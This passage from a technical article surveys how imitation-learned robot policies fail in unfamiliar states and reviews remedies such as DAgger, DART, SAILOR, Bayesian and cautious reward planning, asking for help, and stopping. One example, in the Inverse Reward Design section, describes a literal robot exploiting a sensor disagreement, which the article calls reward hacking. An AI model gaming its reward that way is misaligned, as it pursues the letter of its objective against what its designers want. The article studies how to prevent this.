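Recent robot benchmarks test unseen states more directly. Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and learn mainly by copying demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the tasks from LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark for these models, under controlled changes. Modest changes to the camera or the arm's starting position reduced success from 95 per cent to below 30.

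*DIVA* (2026) reports that the full benchmark has 10,030 variants, of which 1,550 change the arm's starting position. The benchmark's official protocol trains a policy only on the standard demonstrations, so no reward is learned. Newer models do better, but the same changes remain the hardest. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that succeeded on 96.75 per cent of the standard tasks managed 60.77 per cent from new starting positions and 65.67 per cent with new camera views. Its success rate stayed at about 94 per cent with new background textures and about 95 per cent with new lighting. *E0.5* (2026) reports success rates of 83.74 per cent from new starting positions and 88.78 per cent overall.

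A new starting position doesn't change the task, the objects or the physics, so any reward that correctly described the task before still does. These failures therefore look like drift or a narrow range of training states, and practice with a good reward might reduce them. The benchmarks don't test this, because they don't retrain the models on a learned or true reward.

Performance on standard tasks poorly predicts which model will be reliable when conditions change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models. The most robust averaged 85.31 per cent under changed conditions but ranked below several others on the standard tasks. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed only the robot's equipment, such as camera placement and control timing. Nine models scored between 93 and 98 per cent before the changes. Average success across the eight tested on every suite fell to 77 per cent with moderate changes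 and 51 per cent with the most severe.

### A test protocol

An engineer should choose the test conditions before training and keep them out of it. The recent benchmarks provide useful models for the design. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies 22 kinds of disturbance at several levels of severity and compares each result with an undisturbed run of the same task, for a total of 93,800 runs across seven policies. LIBERO-RIG changes one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see what caused a failure. For a driving policy, the protocol could run as follows:

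1. **Held-out starting states.** Start the car in lanes, at speeds and in traffic that the recordings rarely or never contain. Include some of the expert's usual starting states for comparison.
2. **Changed dynamics.** Reduce the grip of the tyres or increase the car's weight in steps. At each step, also test a policy trained on the true reward, since even the best driver will crash more often on ice.
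3. **Forced perturbations.** Take over the steering for half a second, push the car towards the verge, and hand control back. Record whether it returns to its lane and how large a push it can handle. Separately, change single inputs that should not affect the decision, such as the dashboard light.
4. **Retraining.** Wherever the original policy fails, train new policies on the learned and true rewards to find the cause. This is the most expensive step, so it makes sense to save it for failures that matter.

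The engineer also needs to measure how far each test state is from the demonstrations. A simple measure is the distance to the nearest recorded state, after putting all the features on a common scale. It should use only features that matter for the task, or a new cloud pattern will count as a new situation. The best distance for grouping results is the one at the start of the run or just after a push, because later distances depend on how well the policy drives. Recording when the car first leaves the range of the demonstrations helps to reveal drift.

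Results should appear separately for each range of distances. If a policy fails on 2 per cent of familiar starts and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and only one start in twenty is unfamiliar, the overall failure rate is 3.9 per cent, which hides how often the policy fails on unfamiliar starts. Each group also needs enough runs. Even 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Some runs should repeat the same conditions because, as *RoboSeed* cautions, a single success doesn't show that the policy would succeed again.

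## How to repair the policy or make it ask for help in unfamiliar states

The right repair depends on which failure the retraining test reveals. Too little practice is the easiest to fix, because it takes only more reinforcement learning in the simulator. Fixing drift or a wrong reward takes more of the expert's time, more practice in the real environment, or an assumption about what the expert would have wanted. Without any of these, a policy can still detect that it is in an unfamiliar state and stop.

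### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the examples of recovery that ordinary recordings lack by letting the learner drive:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy to copy the recording.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
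4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over at randomly chosen steps. Otherwise the expert ends up labeling states that the first policies reach but a better policy would never visit.

The uTε bound on drift requires a low error rate in the states that the learner visits, and DAgger measures exactly that. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

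J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. Doubling the length of the task doubles the main term, whereas it quadruples the εT² bound for cloning. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. On a cliff road, one mistake can cost the whole rest of the trip, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

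Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person provided about 1,000 steering labels per lap. After five rounds of one lap each, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it never fell. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike.

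In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never included what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same places at first, but the expert labeled those states with the actions it would take, and the policies learned to get free.

An expert can label twenty laps at five decisions a second in a little over an hour, which is practical for a video game. On a real road, the expert would have to turn a steering wheel that doesn't control the car while an untrained policy drives it towards the verge.

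### Disturbing the expert instead

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration, so the car wanders slightly and the expert has to steer it back. This records recoveries without giving control to a bad policy.

The noise should be about as large as the learner's own errors. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains how DART achieves this. The difference between the learner's trajectories and the disturbed expert's is at most

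T √(½ KL)

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions over trajectories. If the noise is normally distributed, this bound is smallest when its variance equals the average squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. A learner that is typically two degrees off in its steering therefore calls for noise with a standard deviation of two degrees. DART estimates the difference on the expert's trajectories, so the learner doesn't have to drive.

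On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent during data collection, while the policies that DAgger had to run earned 80 per cent less than the expert. When a real robot grasped objects in clutter, DART performed 62 per cent better than behaviour cloning on average. But the recoveries in DART's data start close to the expert's usual path, so they won't help a car that has already spun round.

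If all the data come from the same map, adding labels or noise can't reveal a missing reward weight, such as the delivery robot's puddle weight. Revealing it takes demonstrations in other environments, though the demonstrators don't have to be excellent. Kim and colleagues prove that imperfect demonstrators can together rule out every reward under which the optimal policy scores poorly, if their behaviour is varied enough and the engineer has reliable limits on how far each one falls short of optimal.

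### Searching for corrections without more labels

A robot can also learn to correct itself from the original demonstrations plus practice. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) start with a cloned policy and train three more components. A world model predicts the result of each action. A reward model scores how closely a predicted state resembles the expert's. A critic estimates the reward beyond the end of the plan.

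At each step, the cloned policy proposes the next eight actions. SAILOR generates 256 variations of this plan, simulates each one in the world model, and scores it as

R(z₀) + γR(z₁) + … + γ⁷R(z₇) + γ⁸V(z₈)

where z₀ to z₈ are the predicted states, R is the reward model and V is the critic. It then generates new variations around the best ones. After six such rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan and starts again. If the original plan would make the gripper miss a handle by a centimetre, a variation that shifts it across should score higher.

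The reward model works much like GAIL's discriminator, and SAILOR keeps refitting it throughout practice. SAILOR also periodically labels recent states with its planner's corrections and trains the cloned policy on those labels, as in DAgger but with the planner replacing the expert.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or fitting a tool into a slot, in which the robot worked from camera images. Each task came with between one and 100 demonstrations and allowed 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice. On every task and at all three dataset sizes, SAILOR succeeded more often than a clone trained on the same demonstrations. The gap was especially large when demonstrations were few. On three tasks, the researchers gave the clone up to 200 demonstrations, but its performance levelled off after about 100 and stayed below SAILOR's.

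Much of SAILOR's efficiency comes from its world model. An IRL method that trained the policy directly, without a world model, could not match SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

More search might have exploited errors in the reward model, but trying eight times as many variations did not reduce success. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the reward can be reused elsewhere, because the search makes only local changes to the cloned policy's plan, on a task where the reward had been refitted many times. The world model is also accurate only near states that the expert or the learner has visited. SAILOR is therefore a remedy for drift, but it needs more practice if the dynamics change, and practice won't determine a reward weight that the demonstrations leave undecided.

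### Keeping a distribution over rewards

A policy can avoid relying on an undecided weight if the algorithm keeps track of which weights are undecided. Bayesian IRL does this by assigning a probability to every candidate reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir, which uses the Boltzmann model of the expert. Bayes' rule then gives

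P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Π [ exp(βQ_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_R(s, b)) ]

Here P(R) is the prior probability of reward R, and Q_R is the Boltzmann model's Q under that reward. The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and the sum runs over all actions b the expert could have taken.

Suppose two rewards are equally likely at first, and the expert's action has a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. After one such action, the probability of the first reward rises to 64 per cent, and after five, to 95 per cent. However, demonstrations on a map without puddles never change the odds between two rewards that differ only in the puddle weight, so that weight stays as uncertain as it was in the prior.

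This formula can also use DAgger's labels, since each one pairs a state with the expert's action. The main difficulty is computation. The usual approach samples rewards with a random walk that visits likely rewards more often, and each new candidate requires solving a decision problem. Wu and colleagues note that when actions are continuous, even the sum in the denominator can be hard to compute.

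### The lava example

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to hand-written rewards. It treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interprets it based on the environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The design environment has no lava, and the designer doesn't think of it. The written reward therefore doesn't penalize lava, and a robot that follows it literally will drive straight through.

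Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the design environment. The probability that the true weights are w, given the written weights w̃, is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where φ̃ contains the feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the design environment, β measures the designer's skill, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Since there is no lava in that environment, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every possible written reward. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and its distribution remains the prior. The weights on dirt and grass do affect the formula, so the robot becomes more certain about those.

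The robot then has to plan cautiously, because uncertainty alone won't keep it out of the lava. Suppose each dirt cell is worth −1 point, and a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, −1 or +8. The direct route crosses five dirt cells and three lava cells, while a detour crosses 14 dirt cells.

| Route | Average reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through lava | −8 | −35 |
| Detour on dirt | −14 | −14 |

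A robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour around the lava even though nobody told it that lava is dangerous, whereas a robot that maximises its average reward drives through it.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions of this kind of planning. The robot can take the worst case over whole trajectories, as in the example, or separately in each state. The second version is more pessimistic because a different reward can be the worst in each state. Another version compares each state's reward with that of some reference features.

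The same caution works for rewards learned from demonstrations. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations turns the written reward into demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave in the design environment under that reward, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum entropy IRL.

The approach can also prevent some reward hacking. In one test, two sensors always agreed during design, but in the new environment there were cells that one sensor read as grass and the other read as the target. The literal robot went to those cells, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In harder tests, the cautious robot avoided lava even though it had no specific feature for it, because lava produced unusual raw sensor readings. But if the sensors gave the same readings for lava and dirt, the robot would have no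 reason for caution.

### What caution costs

Planning for the worst case can make a robot useless. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the examples of a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because it might be lava and a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, lets the engineer choose how cautious to be by maximising

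λ · E[V(π)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[V(π)]

The first term is the policy's average value over the distribution of rewards. The second is its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 10 per cent. Setting λ = 1 gives no weight to risk, and setting λ = 0 gives weight only to the worst cases.

Suppose a robot always loses 10 points by taking a detour. A shortcut over an unfamiliar surface loses it 2 points under 95 per cent of the sampled rewards and 60 under the other 5 per cent. The shortcut loses 4.9 points on average, less than the detour. But in the worst 10 per cent of cases, it loses 60 points half the time and 2 the other half, so the CVaR is −31. The robot takes the shortcut only if λ is above about 0.8. An engineer might accept a λ that high for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car.

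Value at risk, a simpler measure, would not show the danger here. It is the value at the edge of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, which is −2, and it does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond that point are.

Brown and colleagues show that a linear program can find the best policy efficiently when the dynamics are known and the numbers of states and actions are limited. In their experiments, BROIL had higher average returns and was more robust than earlier methods that ignored risk or planned for the worst case. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

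Adjusting λ is less useful when everything is unfamiliar. If every road in a new city has a surface that the robot has never seen, every route is terrible under some sampled reward, and the most cautious choice is to stay put. Raising λ will get the robot moving, but it will then choose a route based on the average reward under a prior that the demonstrations did not update.

BROIL can partly avoid this problem by comparing the policy's value with the expert's under each reward. If the expert also has to cross ten cells of the new surface, the unknown weight cancels out. This requires an estimate of what the expert would do in the new city, which recordings from the old one may not provide.

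### Asking the demonstrator

A robot without a safe option could ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns no reward and asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. It assigns a probability to each of many models of how the demonstrator acts, and considers only the models that are probable enough. It takes each action by itself with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

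For example, two models might disagree about what a driver will do at a junction:

| | Left | Straight on | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – |
| Imitator | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If both models gave the same probabilities, the imitator would never ask. Each answer helps rule out wrong models, so the imitator should ask less often over time.

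Taking the minimum limits how much harm the imitator can do. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those it considers, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Including the times it asks, the total probability of an action is at most (1 + q) times the demonstrator's, where q is the probability of asking at that step. These factors multiply over a run. If the values of q never add up to more than 3, any event is at most e³, or about 20, times as likely as with the demonstrator in control. A crash that the demonstrator would have once in a million runs would happen at most about 20 times in a million. The bound requires no assumptions about the environment, so it also holds in unseen states.

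This approach assumes that the set of models includes the true one, and whether it does depends on a threshold α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior probability of the true model, which has to be estimated because nobody knows it. A lower threshold is safer, but it keeps more models in the set, so the agent asks more questions.

A policy that asks for help needs a demonstrator who can answer before the next decision is due. This is realistic for a delivery robot that can wait on the pavement, but not for a car making ten decisions a second. In apprenticeship learning, an engineer could train a policy on each of several sampled rewards and ask the demonstrator wherever the policies choose different actions.

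### Stopping when the dynamics have changed

Goel and colleagues study a policy that can stop partway through a task. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, needs recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, plus recordings of only the same expert's states in the new environment, such as dashcam footage from another city.

SeqRejectron finds the policies that agree with every recorded action, picks one to drive, and picks a small group of the others as validators. The driving policy stops the first time a validator would take a different action. Any of the policies that fit the recordings could be the expert's, so the algorithm uses the footage from the new environment to choose validators that will usually disagree with the driving policy before it departs from the expert.

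The guarantee covers two quantities. One is how often the policy stops in the training environment, where it should hardly ever need to. The other is its extra cost compared with the expert in the new environment before it stops, as a share of the largest possible total cost. With n recordings of each kind and |Π| candidate policies, both are at most

6 √( 6k · log|Π| / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is log₂(5/δ) rounded up. The bound holds however much the dynamics change, and the length of the task doesn't appear in it. But it requires a lot of data. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, bringing both quantities below 10 per cent takes about 2.1 million recordings of each kind.

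Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments, with the expert taking over whenever the policy stopped. It did well with only 30 labelled demonstrations. When they made a pendulum 40 per cent heavier, handing over to the expert recovered 99.8 per cent of the gap in performance between the original policy and the expert. When they cut a walking robot's motor torque to 40 per cent of its original value, the figure was 51 per cent. Results for three Atari games fell between these two. In the training environments, the policy stopped in 1.6 to 6.2 per cent of episodes.

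Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four environments, randomly chosen validators did about as well. It mattered more that the validators could disagree at all. On the walking robot, validators that were copies of the driving policy recovered only 16 per cent of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with it in the new environment recovered 51 per cent.

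The method didn't help after a single shove at the start of an episode, because the states that followed looked familiar. There is also no general limit on how often the policy stops in the new environment, and after a large change it may stop almost every time. The policy also needs a safe way to stop, which a car has on a quiet street but not in the middle lane of a highway. The expert may never have been in the new environment, in which case there is no footage from it.

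### Borrowing an answer from outside the demonstrations

General knowledge can also fill the gaps in the reward. GIFT, a method from Amin and colleagues, guesses the intent behind a demonstration and changes the robot's description of the new situation without changing the learned reward.

To find the intent behind the demonstrations, GIFT gives a language model descriptions of them and of ordinary behaviour in the same scenes, such as a shortest path, and prompts it to explain the difference. The language model then matches each new object that matters for this intent to a familiar one and treats the rest as distractors. For example, it treats modelling clay as a paintbrush if the intent is to pack art supplies, but as a distractor if the intent is to set aside painting supplies.

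Amin and colleagues measured how often each method's reward picked the trajectory a person would prefer from a pair. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20 per cent on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent on the simpler tasks of placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. In tests with a real robot arm, its rewards were higher for packing modelling clay and storing a phone than for doing the same with irrelevant objects.

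GIFT assumes that every relevant new object has a familiar counterpart. A delivery robot trained on road and grass has no counterpart for a puddle. If GIFT matched the puddle to grass, the robot would avoid the puddle only as strongly as it avoids grass, although the true penalty is 18 times as large. GIFT also relies on clean object descriptions, and it doesn't measure its confidence or withhold an answer when confidence is low.

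Lazzati and Metelli fill the gaps without outside facts by averaging over the rewards that fit the expert. They choose a range of rewards that gives every policy equal weight in the training environment, which avoids the bias of averaging over all rewards between −1 and 1. Planning for the average of these rewards, which they call the centroid, finds the policy with the best average performance across them.

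The centroid turns out to be very simple. For an optimal expert, after rescaling, the estimated reward is

- 1 for the expert's action in a state that the expert visited,
- 0 for any other action in that state, and
- 1/A for every action in an unseen state, where A is the number of actions.

If the robot has five actions to choose from, it earns a reward of 0.2 for each step in an unseen state, whichever action it takes. It can earn more by returning to familiar states and repeating what the expert did there, so it tends to do that. Estimating this reward doesn't require a simulator. If the expert visits 1,000 states, each in at least 1 per cent of runs, about 990 demonstrations are enough to recover the reward exactly with 95 per cent probability.

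Repeating the expert's actions is not always sensible. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the controls in the new environment are reversed, so the action "right" moves the agent left. Their policy still tries to repeat the expert's actions, which is correct if the expert cared about the actions themselves but wrong if the expert was trying to reach a particular place. The centroid also treats all unseen states alike, so it can't distinguish lava from clean pavement.

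### Matching the remedy to the failure

It makes sense to fix drift first, with practice or labels, and then use any remaining expert time on environments that expose missing reward weights. Cautious planning, asking for help and stopping are better used as safeguards against situations the engineer didn't anticipate. If the expert is unavailable, a language model's guess is worth trying, but someone should check it before the robot acts on it.

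| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it needs | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More practice on the same reward | Too little practice | A sound reward and a simulator | Computing time |
| DAgger | Drift | An expert to label the learner's states | Bad policies have to run during training |
| Noise injection (DART) | Drift | An expert who can correct disturbances | Covers only small errors |
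| Demonstrations in new environments | Missing reward weights | Environments with the missing features | Expert time, and someone must suspect the gap |
| SAILOR | Drift | Up to 500,000 steps of practice | Works only near states already visited |
| Cautious planning over many rewards | Missing reward weights | A distribution over rewards, and features that reveal novelty | Paralysis when everything is new |
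| Asking the demonstrator | Unfamiliar states of any kind | A demonstrator on call, and a good set of models | Delays and interruptions |
| SeqRejectron | Changed dynamics | Footage of the expert in the new environment | May stop almost every time |
| GIFT | Rewards that don't cover new objects | A language model and clean object descriptions | Fails without a familiar counterpart |
| Reward centroid | Choosing among rewards that fit equally well | Demonstrations only | Repeats actions even if their effects have changed |
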